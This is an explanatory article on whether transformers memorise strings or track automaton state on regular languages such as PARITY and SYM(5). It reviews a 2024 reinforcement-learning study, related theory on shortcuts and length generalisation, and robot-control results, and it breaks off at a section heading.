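# Memorising strings or computing state: transformers on regular languages, and why their returns fall on longer inputs

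## Background: automata, two kinds of sequence network, and reward

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise by reading each string once, from left to right. Regular languages are the lowest level of the Chomsky hierarchy, the standard ranking of languages by the kind of machine needed to recognise them. They make good test problems for neural networks because each has a known correct procedure, which is to keep a state, update it at each symbol, and accept or reject the string based on the final state.

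A transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models, need not work that way, because it has the whole string in view and can leave the computation until the end. In *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs*, Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach several kinds of network to judge strings from three regular languages. They described the transformer's behaviour on one of these languages as "more like memorizing all the different strings", and blamed this for its lower returns, meaning that it collected less reward. Whether "memorizing" is the right word depends on what a state is and on what each kind of network can do with a string.

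### Automata and regular languages

A deterministic finite automaton consists of a finite set of states, a finite alphabet of symbols, a transition function, a start state and a set of accepting states. The transition function takes the current state and the next symbol and gives the new state:

$$s_t = \delta(s_{t-1}, w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the symbol at position $t$ and $s_t$ is the state after reading it. The automaton begins in the start state, applies this rule to each symbol in turn, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. It recognises a language if it accepts every string in the language and no others. A language is regular if some automaton of this kind recognises it.

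PARITY is the language of binary strings with an even number of 1s. Its automaton has two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", which is also the only accepting state. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it alone. On the string 10110 the run goes like this:

| Symbol read | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | even | odd |
| 0 | odd | odd |
| 1 | odd | even |
| 1 | even | odd |
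| 0 | odd | odd |

The run ends in "odd", so the automaton correctly rejects the string, which contains three 1s. After the fourth symbol, the automaton stores only the state "odd". It doesn't need to record how many 1s it has read or where they were, and it doesn't do so.

### State as compression

A history is the full sequence of symbols read so far. Two different histories are interchangeable for a language if appending the same continuation to both always gives two strings that are either both in the language or both outside it. In PARITY, 10110 and 1 are interchangeable, but 1 and 11 are not, because even with nothing appended, 11 is in PARITY and 1 is not.

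Malkin (2024), in *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem and Implications*, a handout for a Columbia University course, calls a string $z$ a distinguishing extension of histories $x$ and $y$ if exactly one of $xz$ and $yz$ is in the language. The empty string counts as an extension, and it distinguishes 1 from 11 because only one of them is in the language. Two histories belong to the same class if no extension distinguishes them. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a language is regular exactly when the number of classes is finite, and the smallest automaton for the language has one state per class. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the theorem independently in the late 1950s.

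To prove this, suppose two histories bring an automaton to the same state. Any continuation then produces the same run and the same verdict for both, so the histories belong to one class. The University of Chicago lecture notes *CMSC 28000 — Lecture 11* describe this as forgetting, since the automaton keeps no record of what distinguished two strings once they reach the same state. An automaton therefore needs at least one state for each class. One per class is also enough, because we can let the classes themselves be the states and let symbol $a$ lead from the class of $x$ to the class of $xa$. This rule is consistent because interchangeable histories stay interchangeable after the same symbol.

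In the smallest automaton, two histories share a state exactly when every continuation is either accepted after both or rejected after both. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, split this into two requirements that can be checked separately. Sequences that lead to the same state must have the same set of accepted continuations (compression), and sequences that lead to different states must have different sets (distinction).

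For PARITY, the $2^n$ binary histories of length $n$ (33,554,432 at length 25) reduce to two states, one for an even number of 1s and one for an odd number. Each state covers half of the histories, because flipping the first symbol pairs each even history with an odd one.

Some regular languages need automata with many states. Malkin gives the example of strings whose $n$-th symbol from the end is a 1. Any two different strings of length $n$ differ at some position, and appending the right number of symbols makes that position the $n$-th from the end. The smallest automaton therefore needs $2^n$ states, in effect one for every possible content of the last $n$ symbols. Other languages have no finite automaton at all. To check that a string has as many 0s as 1s, for example, a machine must distinguish a run of one 0 from a run of two, a run of three, and so on without limit.

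### EVEN PAIRS and SYM(5)

Lu and colleagues used two languages besides PARITY. One of them, EVEN PAIRS, contains the binary strings whose first and last symbols are equal. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) describes the same set as the strings in which the adjacent pairs 01 and 10 occur an even number of times in total, which gives the language its name. The two descriptions are equivalent because each such pair is a change of symbol, and an even number of changes brings a string back to its first symbol. Delétang and colleagues describe a two-state machine for this task, apparently counting only the remembered first symbol. A strict automaton needs five states, a start state and one for each combination of first and latest symbol, because its state after every symbol must determine whether the string so far is accepted.

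SYM(5) also has five states, numbered 0 to 4, and state 0 is both the start state and the accepting state. Each of its two symbols permutes the states. The symbol 0 moves every state one step round a cycle of five. The symbol 1 moves states 0 to 3 one step round a cycle of four and leaves state 4 unchanged.

| Current state | After symbol 0 | After symbol 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
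| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |

The language is the set of strings that bring the automaton back to state 0. SYM(5) is more complex than it looks from the two columns, which differ only in their last two rows. The string 0111 returns states 0, 1 and 2 to themselves and swaps states 3 and 4. Combining this swap of two neighbours with the rotation that a 0 performs can produce all 120 orderings of five items. SYM(5) is named after the symmetric group on five elements, which is the collection of these reorderings.

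The order of the symbols matters in SYM(5). The strings 0001 and 1000 contain the same symbols, and both take the automaton from state 0 to state 3 in their first three steps. The final 1 of 0001 then leads back to state 0 and the automaton accepts, while the final 0 of 1000 leads to state 4 and it rejects. In PARITY, both strings have the same answer because each contains a single 1. Rearranging a string never changes its number of 1s, so a network could solve PARITY by counting them in any order. In SYM(5), the effect of a symbol depends on the state that the earlier symbols led to, so counting the 0s and 1s is not enough.

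Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, build their experiments on the same contrast. They use addition modulo a fixed number (PARITY is the case of modulo 2) to represent tasks where order doesn't matter, and reorderings of five items to represent tasks where it does. They chose the latter partly because of an earlier result that a system able to track the position in a chess game could also solve the five-item problem. The kind of bookkeeping these toy languages require also arises in more realistic tasks.

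### Recurrent networks and transformers

A neural network works with lists of numbers, so the first step is to turn each symbol into a vector $u_t$. A recurrent network then computes a hidden vector $h_t$ from the previous hidden vector and the new symbol. In the simplest version,

$$h_t = \sigma(A h_{t-1} + B u_t + c)$$

where training sets the matrices $A$ and $B$ and the vector $c$, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each entry. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), a widely used recurrent design, has a more elaborate formula of the same general form.

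Like the automaton, a recurrent network applies the same update rule at every symbol, using the same weights each time. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a recurrent network can imitate any finite automaton if its update formula can express the transition function. For PARITY, a single entry of the hidden vector is enough, with 0 for "even" and 1 for "odd". Many papers call $h_t$ the "hidden state", but the network's ability to represent the automaton's state doesn't guarantee that training will make $h_t$ encode it.

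A transformer keeps a vector for every position and lets the positions exchange information through attention. From the vector at each position $i$ a layer computes three new vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. In a causal transformer, position $t$ draws only on itself and earlier positions, and the output of attention there is a weighted average of values:

$$a_t = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{t,i} = \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_i}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{q_t \cdot k_j}}$$

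The product $q_t \cdot k_i$ scores how relevant position $i$ is to position $t$. The formula on the right, called softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. With three positions and scores of 3, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. Raising one score lowers the weight of every other position, but no weight ever reaches zero.

The weighted average does not depend on the order of the earlier vectors, so the usual design adds a position vector to each symbol's vector before the first layer. After attention, a small feedforward network processes each position separately, which completes the layer. The next layer repeats these steps on the results with its own weights. Some studies leave out the causal restriction. For example, the main transformer in Delétang and colleagues' experiments lets every position attend to the entire input.

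*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes a transformer as retaining its whole history and often not selecting what is relevant until it has to produce an answer, whereas a recurrent network filters information as it arrives. Ebrahimi and colleagues stress that a recurrent network cannot go back to earlier symbols, so its hidden vector must already contain anything required later. A transformer can recompute the answer from the whole history at every position.

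A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it has no step that it can repeat as often as the string requires. Liu and colleagues note that there may be as few as six layers for an input of thousands of tokens (the units, here symbols, that the network reads). This design is much of the transformer's practical appeal, since each layer can process all positions in parallel, while a recurrent network must go through the string one symbol at a time. But *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) points out that tracking a state takes an update at every input, and the depth a transformer applies to each token stays the same however long the sequence grows. A transformer could use its first layer for the first state update, its second layer for the second, and so on, but six layers would cover only the first six symbols. If a six-layer transformer answers correctly on a string of 25 symbols, it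 is doing something other than one update per layer.

### Reward under partial observation

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour so as to collect more of them. Often the agent cannot observe everything that matters. The standard model of that situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the environment is in some state $s_t$, which the agent does not see. The agent receives an observation $o_t$ that depends on $s_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. It then collects a reward $R(s_t, a_t)$, and the environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. The total reward from one episode is the return:

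$$G = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t)$$

The goal of training is the highest average return. Like most of the field, Lu and colleagues use a discount factor, which makes later rewards count slightly less during training.

Since a single observation may be ambiguous, the agent has to base its actions on the history, but it rarely needs all of it. Suppose the task is to guess a hidden number between 1 and 100, and the replies are "higher" or "lower". After a dozen guesses, the agent only needs to remember the lowest and highest numbers still possible. Mozer and colleagues use a similar game to explain the term belief state, a compact summary of what an agent knows about its environment that is sufficient for acting well. For a regular language, the automaton's state is such a summary.

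Lu and colleagues turn a language into a POMDP by showing the agent a string one symbol at a time, then giving a reward of 1 if it correctly judges whether the string belongs to the language and 0 if it doesn't. The average return is therefore the share of strings the agent judges correctly. For PARITY, guessing gives an average return of 0.5, because half of all strings of any given length belong to the language.

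### New strings and longer strings

An unseen string may have a length that occurred in training, or it may be longer than any training string. Staying accurate on these longer strings is called length generalisation.

Delétang and colleagues trained networks on strings of 1 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. Even within the training range, nearly all of the longest strings are new to the network. Training ran for a million steps of 128 strings each, spread evenly over the 40 lengths, so it included about 3.2 million strings of length 40. There are about 1.1 trillion binary strings of that length, so training covered at most three in a million. High accuracy at length 40 is therefore a kind of generalisation, but it doesn't show that the network has found a rule that works at length 400.

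Lu and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning terms. If episodes have a maximum length, training and evaluation strings come from the same distribution, and success resembles fitting in ordinary supervised learning. Length generalisation is involved only when that limit is removed. Nobody can test every length, and Delétang and colleagues note that success on strings of up to 500 symbols is strong evidence of a correct algorithm but does not prove that it works at any length. They add that when a network fails on long strings, better weights may exist that training did not find.

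Ebrahimi and colleagues report that, in earlier studies, transformers trained on state-tracking tasks commonly solved unseen strings of lengths within the training range but were not consistently correct on longer ones.

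## The experiment in which transformer agents seemed to memorise strings

Transformers had become a popular choice for reinforcement learning agents that need a memory, but they often took a lot of data to train. At the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, Lu and colleagues argued that more data alone would not solve the problem. They started from evidence, including that of Delétang and colleagues, that transformers do badly on some regular languages. Any regular language can serve as a reinforcement learning task, so a weakness on these languages is also a weakness in reinforcement learning.

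### Turning a language into a task with rewards

The construction adds an end marker, #, to the alphabet. The environment's hidden state is a pair $(q_t, w_t)$, where $w_t$ is the current symbol and $q_t$ is the automaton's state before reading it. The agent sees only $w_t$. After an ordinary symbol the environment moves to

$$(q_{t+1}, w_{t+1}), \qquad q_{t+1} = \delta(q_t, w_t)$$

with $w_{t+1}$ drawn at random, and the agent receives nothing. When the marker comes up, the episode ends, and the agent's last action counts as its verdict. For PARITY and the string 101, an episode looks like this:

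| Step | Hidden state | Agent sees | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (even, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (odd, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (odd, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | (even, #) | # | 1 for "accept", 0 for "reject" |

The agent has to choose "accept" or "reject" at every step, but only the choice at the marker matters.

Lu and colleagues use this construction to show that a method able to solve every POMDP could also recognise every regular language. A network that can't recognise one of these languages therefore fails on at least one POMDP. We can't infer from this which other partially observed tasks are hard for it. Lu and colleagues classify transformers as well suited to tasks that only require recalling a few past observations, and they knew of no existing task with discrete states that is as hard as SYM(5).

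### The networks and their training

They compared three networks. One was a causal transformer modelled on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and another was an LSTM. The third was a linear recurrent unit, or LRU, which updates its hidden vector by the rule

$$h_t = \Lambda h_{t-1} + u_t$$

where $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix. Each entry of the old vector is multiplied by its own fixed number, and the new input is then added. Training sets these numbers, and any nonlinear processing happens between the layers.

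All three networks were small. The transformer had two layers of width 64 with two attention heads (copies of the attention mechanism that run side by side), or roughly 100,000 weights in the usual design. The LRU also had two layers of width 64, and the LSTM had one layer of width 128.

The agents were trained with DQN (deep Q-network), in which the network learns to predict the return from each action, and the agent takes the action with the higher prediction. At the end marker, the correct prediction for a verdict is its reward, 1 or 0. Before the marker, training moves each prediction towards the highest prediction at the next symbol multiplied by the discount factor, 0.99. The network therefore learns which strings belong to the language only from the reward at the marker.

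Before the marker, neither action affects the reward or the next symbol. An agent that always judges correctly will collect 1 whether the automaton is now in "even" or "odd", so its predictions before the marker do not depend on the state. Training therefore does not reward a network for encoding the state in its hidden vectors at position 10 or 20. A recurrent network must still carry the state, or something that determines it, past those positions, while a transformer can leave computing the state until the marker.

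The command that Lu and colleagues published with their code for PARITY sets a maximum string length of 25 and 40,000 training episodes. Those episodes contain at most about a million symbols and cover at most 0.12% of the binary strings of length 25. The paper lists 0.4, 1 and 2 million environment steps for the language tasks, which would fit 40,000 episodes at lengths of 10, 25 and 50. To test length generalisation, Lu and colleagues trained on strings of up to 25 symbols, then tested on strings about half that length and on strings 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 16 and 32 symbols longer than the 25-symbol maximum, so the longest test strings had 57 symbols.

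### What guessing earns

A return can only be interpreted against a baseline, which is what an agent could earn without having learned the language. The PARITY baseline of 0.5 also applies to EVEN PAIRS for strings longer than one symbol, because the last symbol of a random string matches the first with probability one half.

In SYM(5), each symbol permutes the five states, so long random strings end in each state almost equally often. Only one state is accepting. At length 25, 19.8% of all binary strings belong to the language, so an agent that rejects every string gets a return of 0.80. The same agent would get 0.81 if training lengths were spread evenly from 1 to 25. A SYM(5) agent with a return of 0.8 may therefore have learned no more about its language than a PARITY agent with a return of 0.5.

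These figures assume that 0s and 1s are equally likely and that most strings are reasonably long. Neither Lu and colleagues' paper nor the instructions with their code give the probabilities. The paper says only that the next symbol is "randomly sampled" from the alphabet and the marker. If 0, 1 and # were equally likely, a third of the strings would be empty and the average length would be two symbols. Always accepting would then earn 0.67 on PARITY, because the empty string contains an even number of 1s, and always rejecting would earn only 0.61 on SYM(5). But only about one string in 25,000 would reach length 25, so an experiment about string length probably didn't use these probabilities.

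An agent also gets almost no credit for partial work on PARITY and SYM(5). If it ignores a single symbol of a random PARITY string, it falls back to 0.5. On SYM(5), an agent that attends only to the last few symbols of a long string does no better than 0.8, because the state before those symbols could be any of the five, and the symbols only permute them. Partial work helps much more on EVEN PAIRS, where two symbols determine the answer.

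### Returns on the three languages

All three networks learned to judge short strings. As the strings grew longer, the LSTM's performance fell least and the transformer's generally fell most, but the pattern differed between languages.

Even at the longest training setting, all three networks solved EVEN PAIRS. Lu and colleagues attribute the transformer's success to attention, which suits the task because it can fetch the first symbol directly and compare it with the last. The transformer did better than the LRU on strings longer than those in training, but it too failed once the strings were long enough.

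On PARITY, the LSTM learned much better than both the LRU and the transformer. On inputs longer than those used in training, the LSTM generalised best, and the LRU clearly outperformed the transformer.

The transformer did worst on SYM(5), where it could not solve even the middle of the three length settings. Lu and colleagues then trained larger transformers on strings of up to 25 symbols, varying the hidden size and the number of layers, and saw no significant improvement. They had expected this from a theorem about networks of fixed depth. The experiment can't confirm the theorem, because the theorem concerns strings that grow without limit and because a larger network can also fail when training doesn't find good weights.

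The transformer therefore began to fail on SYM(5) at lengths within the training range, whereas on EVEN PAIRS it learned the training lengths and failed only on longer strings.

### What the hidden vectors looked like

To see how the networks reached their answers, Lu and colleagues ran them on strings of length 25 and collected the hidden vectors. They plotted the vectors in two dimensions using t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring vectors close together, and coloured each point by the true pair $(q_t, w_t)$.

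For PARITY, the points from the LSTM and the LRU grouped by both automaton state and current symbol, so "odd, reading a 1" was separate from "even, reading a 1". The transformer's points grouped almost entirely by current symbol, with the two states mixed together. Lu and colleagues concluded that the transformer does not process the history until the end marker arrives, and then processes all of it through attention. They compared this behaviour to memorising.

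They also gave each network a silhouette score, a standard measure of how well points fall into given groups. For one vector, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

averaged over all vectors. It approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and it falls below 0 when vectors tend to lie closer to another group than to their own. Here each group consists of the vectors that share a true hidden state.

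| Language | Transformer | LRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | -0.03 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| SYM(5) | -0.13 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| EVEN PAIRS | -0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The transformer has the lowest score in every row, which agrees with the plots, but all the scores are low. A score of 0.12 means a typical vector is only about 12% closer to its own group than to the next one, even for networks that Lu and colleagues credit with learning the state.

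A network can hold the state and still get a low score, because the score counts every entry of the vector equally. Suppose a vector has 64 entries, one of which records the parity exactly while the other 63 contain random 0s and 1s. That one entry is enough to determine the parity without error, but the silhouette score would be about 0.015. The rows also aren't quite comparable. SYM(5) has ten combinations of state and ordinary symbol, while PARITY has four, so a SYM(5) vector has more chances of lying close to some wrong group.

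### How far the evidence supports "memorizing"

The plots and scores are reasonable evidence that the transformer did not keep the automaton's state in an obvious form at each position. Training never required it to, so even a transformer with perfect returns could produce similar plots and scores.

EVEN PAIRS is close to an example of this. The transformer solved the task at the training lengths with a silhouette score of -0.02, about the same as its score on PARITY. Lu and colleagues note that its intermediate vectors reflected the state poorly, while its vectors at the end of the string separated well. The transformer had kept the context available and picked out the first symbol when it needed it. Leaving the work until the end therefore explains low returns only when the language makes that work hard.

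The recurrent networks raise a similar doubt. On PARITY, the LRU had a slightly higher silhouette score than the LSTM but clearly lower returns. If poor separation of the states lowered the returns, the network with the higher score should also have had the higher returns.

The word "memorizing" is a stronger claim still. Lu and colleagues didn't compare accuracy on strings that occurred in training with accuracy on new strings of the same length, which would be the obvious test for lookup. They also use the word loosely, describing EVEN PAIRS in the same passage as solvable by "memorizing the first character", where it can only mean keeping a symbol available for later. In that sense, the remark about PARITY would mean that the transformer keeps the whole string available and distinguishes strings that an automaton would treat alike. That plausibly describes attention, but it leaves open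 what rule the network applies to the string once the marker arrives.

### Robots with part of the observation hidden

Lu and colleagues also tested the three networks on simulated robots, with part of the robots' physical state hidden. Four bodies (Ant, Cheetah, Hopper and Walker) had to learn to move in PyBullet, a physics simulator. In one version the agent saw only positions, and in the other only velocities. Each network could use up to 64 steps of history. The scores are averages over five training runs, where 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to a reference expert.

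| Task | Visible | LRU | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | velocities | 29.8 | 9.4 | 7.4 |
| Ant | positions | 81.2 | 38.2 | 5.7 |
| Cheetah | velocities | 96.8 | 69.3 | 98.1 |
| Cheetah | positions | 109.9 | 88.8 | 112.5 |
| Hopper | velocities | 94.1 | 13.5 | 82.5 |
| Hopper | positions | 147.9 | 23.8 | 184.1 |
| Walker | velocities | 61.7 | 22.3 | 12.2 |
| Walker | positions | 79.3 | 49.5 | 94.6 |

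Lu and colleagues report average scores of 88.2 for the LRU, 74.6 for the LSTM and 39.3 for the transformer, though the LRU's eight scores average 87.6. The LRU beat the transformer on all eight tasks. Lu and colleagues write that the LSTM did too, but by their own scores it was behind on both Ant tasks and on Walker with velocities. About four fifths of the LSTM's overall lead over the transformer comes from Hopper.

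When the agents could observe everything, the gap nearly vanished, with averages of 139.7 for the LRU, 140.3 for the LSTM and 135.0 for the transformer. Lu and colleagues conclude that partial observability caused the transformer's poor results. The comparison does show that their transformer could control these robots. But an agent that observes everything doesn't need its history, so the comparison can't show whether the transformer is unable to work out the hidden state or could do so but is hard to train by reinforcement learning.

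Lu and colleagues also removed the reinforcement learning and trained each network on recorded robot data to reconstruct either the initial or the current physical state from a sequence of observations. The transformer again had notably larger errors than the recurrent networks, which suggests that reinforcement learning was not the only problem. In another experiment, they randomly dropped observations from control tasks. A Decision Transformer, which learns to act from recorded episodes, failed to learn a usable policy without extra information, but versions with a recurrent network in place of the transformer did learn one. In tests of pure long-term memory, however, both the transformer and the LRU far outperformed the LSTM.

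The robot results are harder to relate to regular languages, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the connection is not straightforward when states are continuous. With positions visible, an agent can estimate a velocity by subtracting the previous position from the current one, which takes two observations and no long chain of state updates. If the transformer's difficulty were mainly with such chains, it should do much better on these tasks. It averaged 50.1 on them, about half of the LRU's 104.6. With only velocities visible, it averaged 28.6, about two fifths of the LRU's 70.6. Something other than an inability to track state over many steps probably contributed to the transformer's low scores.

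### Later work on recurrence in reinforcement learning

Research since 2024 has mostly followed up on the robot results and the argument for recurrence, not the language experiment. For example, *Bi-directional Recurrence Improves Transformer in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites Lu and colleagues and adds recurrence to a transformer.

The clearest contrary result is on robot control. In *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2-like transformer to control robots whose positions or velocities were hidden. It outperformed the recurrent baselines, but its results depended heavily on the training setup. For instance, performance collapsed when the part of the agent that chooses actions and the part that predicts returns shared one transformer and both updated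 its weights.

Kachaev and colleagues' best agent combined each observation with the preceding action and reward in a single vector. This can't account for the difference from the earlier study, because Lu and colleagues' transformer already received all three. But the studies differ in many other ways. Kachaev and colleagues used another simulator, MuJoCo, and a transformer with one layer of width 128. They ran each agent only three times and took some of the recurrent results from earlier work, so their result is a weak basis for ranking the architectures. It still shows that a transformer can do well when part of the observation is hidden.

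Their transformer also received only the last ten steps. An agent with such a short window cannot carry a state through a long episode, so its success suggests that these tasks mostly require recent history. Kachaev and colleagues also made t-SNE plots and found clearly separated clusters in their better-performing transformers. These clusters corresponded to different behaviours of the agent, whereas Lu and colleagues looked for clusters that corresponded to the true hidden state.

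A recurrent network, too, can earn high returns without having learned a state update. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, gave the recurrent part of an agent random weights and trained only the layers around it. On seven robot tasks with hidden positions or velocities, the untrained LRU earned an average return of 791.8, which is 95% of the trained LRU's 831.9. For the GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, the figures were 772.9 and 842.8, or 92%. A random recurrent network still mixes each new observation into a trace of earlier ones, and the other layers could evidently extract most of what they needed for these tasks from that trace. This may also explain some of the recurrent networks' advantage in Lu and colleagues' robot experiments.

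Theoretical work also addresses why the LRU might do well. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) proves that a linear update with fixed weights can reproduce the ideal belief about a hidden state that evolves deterministically. If small random disturbances occur, a linear memory can still identify the state with an error that shrinks as the disturbances become rarer. This guarantee does not cover the language tasks, because their hidden state includes the next symbol, which is random. The paper also treats updates whose weights change with the agent's action. With symbols in place of actions, that result would cover PARITY and SYM(5), where every symbol permutes the states, but it does not apply to the LRU, whose weights do not change with the symbol.

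Robot control and the language tasks may test different abilities. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents with untrained recurrent networks failed on tasks requiring exact counting. PARITY is much closer to those tasks than to robot control, since miscounting a single symbol reverses the answer.

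## Answering from the whole string: lookup and shortcuts

A network that computes its answer only at the end of the string may be using lookup, meaning that it has literally memorised a separate answer for each training string. Or it may be using what Liu and colleagues call a shortcut, which applies a correct rule to the whole string in far fewer sequential steps than there are symbols. Neither requires the network to keep the automaton's state at each position, so the hidden vectors that Lu and colleagues plotted are compatible with both. The two differ on strings that the network has never seen.

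### How much lookup can earn

Suppose training draws $N$ random binary strings of length $n$. Any particular string escapes a single draw with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, and it escapes all $N$ draws with probability close to $e^{-N/2^n}$. The share of strings that occur at least once in training is therefore

$$c \approx 1 - e^{-N/2^n}$$

On PARITY, a perfect lookup table answers this share correctly and can only guess the rest, so its expected return is

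$$c + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - c) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{c}{2}$$

With a million training strings, the formula gives:

| Length | Possible strings | Share seen | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

Each extra symbol doubles the number of possible strings, so lookup stops working quite suddenly as strings get longer. It would still score 0.99 at length 18, but at length 25 it would do hardly better than guessing. More data would extend lookup only to slightly longer strings, since seeing half of all strings of length 50 would take about 780 trillion draws.

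Even the largest training budget of Lu and colleagues, 2 million environment steps, allows at most about 80,000 episodes of length 25. These would cover at most 0.24% of the possible strings, and lookup would earn a return of 0.501, so literal lookup can't explain success at that length. It could explain success at length 10, because their 40,000 training episodes would include each of the 1,024 strings about 39 times.

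The transformer may still have memorised its training episodes. It had roughly 100,000 weights and only 40,000 verdicts to store, and DQN trains repeatedly on past episodes. But nearly every evaluation string of length 25 is new, so memorising old verdicts alone would have left the return near 0.5.

Copying the answer of the most similar stored string would not help either, because changing a single symbol always flips the PARITY answer. With 40,000 random strings of length 25 in the table, the closest match to a new string would most often differ from it in three places, and the copied answer would be wrong about two times in three.

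### What counts as a shortcut

Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a family of networks, one for each string length $T$. The network for length $T$ must output the automaton's state after every symbol of every string of that length, and the number of layers must grow more slowly than $T$.

Taken literally, this definition includes lookup, because a network with few layers can store an answer for every string if it is wide enough. It also includes networks that process the string in chunks. For 100 binary symbols, ten layers could each handle ten symbols, but each layer would need a response for each of the 1,024 possible chunks. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring width to grow no faster than a polynomial in the string length and the numbers of states and symbols. Lookup fails this requirement because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with string length.

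The definition does not require a single network to work at more than one length. The network for length 50 may have entirely different weights from the network for length 25. A shortcut can therefore be correct on every string of the length it was built for and still fail on longer ones.

### Counting the 1s

A transformer can compute PARITY with a single-layer shortcut. Attention adds up the 1s, and the feedforward network then finds the remainder after division by 2.

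The first step needs an adjustment because attention averages the first $t$ symbols, dividing their sum by $t$, which changes from one position to the next. Liu and colleagues add an extra position with value zero at the start of the string. It takes just enough of the attention to keep the weight of every real symbol at $1/(2T)$, where $T$ is the maximum string length. For strings of up to 25 symbols, that weight is 0.02. After reading 10110, 11100 or 01011, which each contain three 1s, the layer holds 0.06.

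The feedforward network must then turn 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on into "even", "odd", "even", "odd". It uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Four of these units can produce a bump that is 1 at one chosen count and 0 at every other, and adding the bumps for the odd counts gives the answer. Liu and colleagues describe this step as memorising the remainder function. The network is in effect a table with 26 rows, one for each count from 0 to 25, whereas lookup would need 33.5 million.

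The table has to grow with the string, and Zhu and Chiang (2026) explain why in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*. In PARITY, each additional 1 must flip the answer, so if we plot the network's output against the number of 1s, the graph has to cross the decision threshold $n$ times for strings of length $n$. With $h$ ReLU units, the graph is made of straight pieces with at most $h$ bends, so it can cross at most $h+1$ times. The one-layer transformers they study therefore have no exact solution to PARITY once $n > h + 1$.

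Strings of length 25 need only 24 units by this bound, so it can't explain why an ordinary network would fail at that length, but it does suggest what will happen on longer strings. If training has placed bends only where they are needed for counts up to 25, the graph is a straight line beyond the last bend, so the answer can change at most once more, however many 1s follow. Liu and colleagues note that units with a periodic response, such as a sine, would avoid this problem. For example, $\cos(\pi k)$ equals 1 for every even $k$ and −1 for every odd $k$.

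In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove that no one-layer transformer computes PARITY at every length. The one-layer counter is consistent with this result because it works only up to a length chosen in advance. They also construct a four-layer transformer that is correct at every length, using softmax attention and position vectors that do not depend on the string's length. Earlier constructions had only two or three layers but relied on less practical features, such as position vectors that change with the string's length. Training won't necessarily find a solution that works at every length.

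### Composing symbols in pairs

Counting isn't enough for SYM(5), where the order of the symbols matters. But a network can avoid going through the string one symbol at a time by working with maps instead of states. A map lists where each of the five states ends up. The symbol 0 sends states 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0, so its map is 12340. The map for the symbol 1 is 12304.

Two neighbouring maps combine into one. For the pair 01, state 0 goes to 1 under the first symbol and from there to 2 under the second, so the combined map begins with 2. Doing the same for the other four states gives 23041. Neighbouring pairs then combine into fours, and the fours into eights. For the string 01110010, the rounds are:

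| Round | Part of the string | Combined map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01 | 23041 |
| 1 | 11 | 23014 |
| 1 | 00 | 23401 |
| 1 | 10 | 23410 |
| 2 | 0111 | 01243 |
| 2 | 0010 | 41023 |
| 3 | 01110010 | 41032 |

The final map sends the start state 0 to state 4, so the string is not in the language. Reading one symbol at a time gives the same result in eight steps, through states 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The tree needs only three rounds because it can do all the combinations within a round in parallel. The tree works because the maps can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same.

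Liu and colleagues show that a transformer can carry out one round per layer. In each layer, one attention head reads the map at the current position, and another reads the map 1 position back in the first layer, 2 back in the second, 4 back in the third and so on. The feedforward network then combines the two maps. This works for every finite automaton. A string of $T$ symbols takes $\log_2 T$ layers, rounded up, so 25 symbols take five layers and 100 take seven. The hidden vectors need only 12 entries for a five-state automaton, whatever the length of the string.

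The main transformer in Lu and colleagues' experiment had two layers, too few for this tree at length 25. SYM(5) might still have been possible for it, since a wide enough layer could combine more than two maps at once. Their deeper transformers did not do significantly better, so lack of depth was probably not the only obstacle.

### Splitting an automaton into counters and memories

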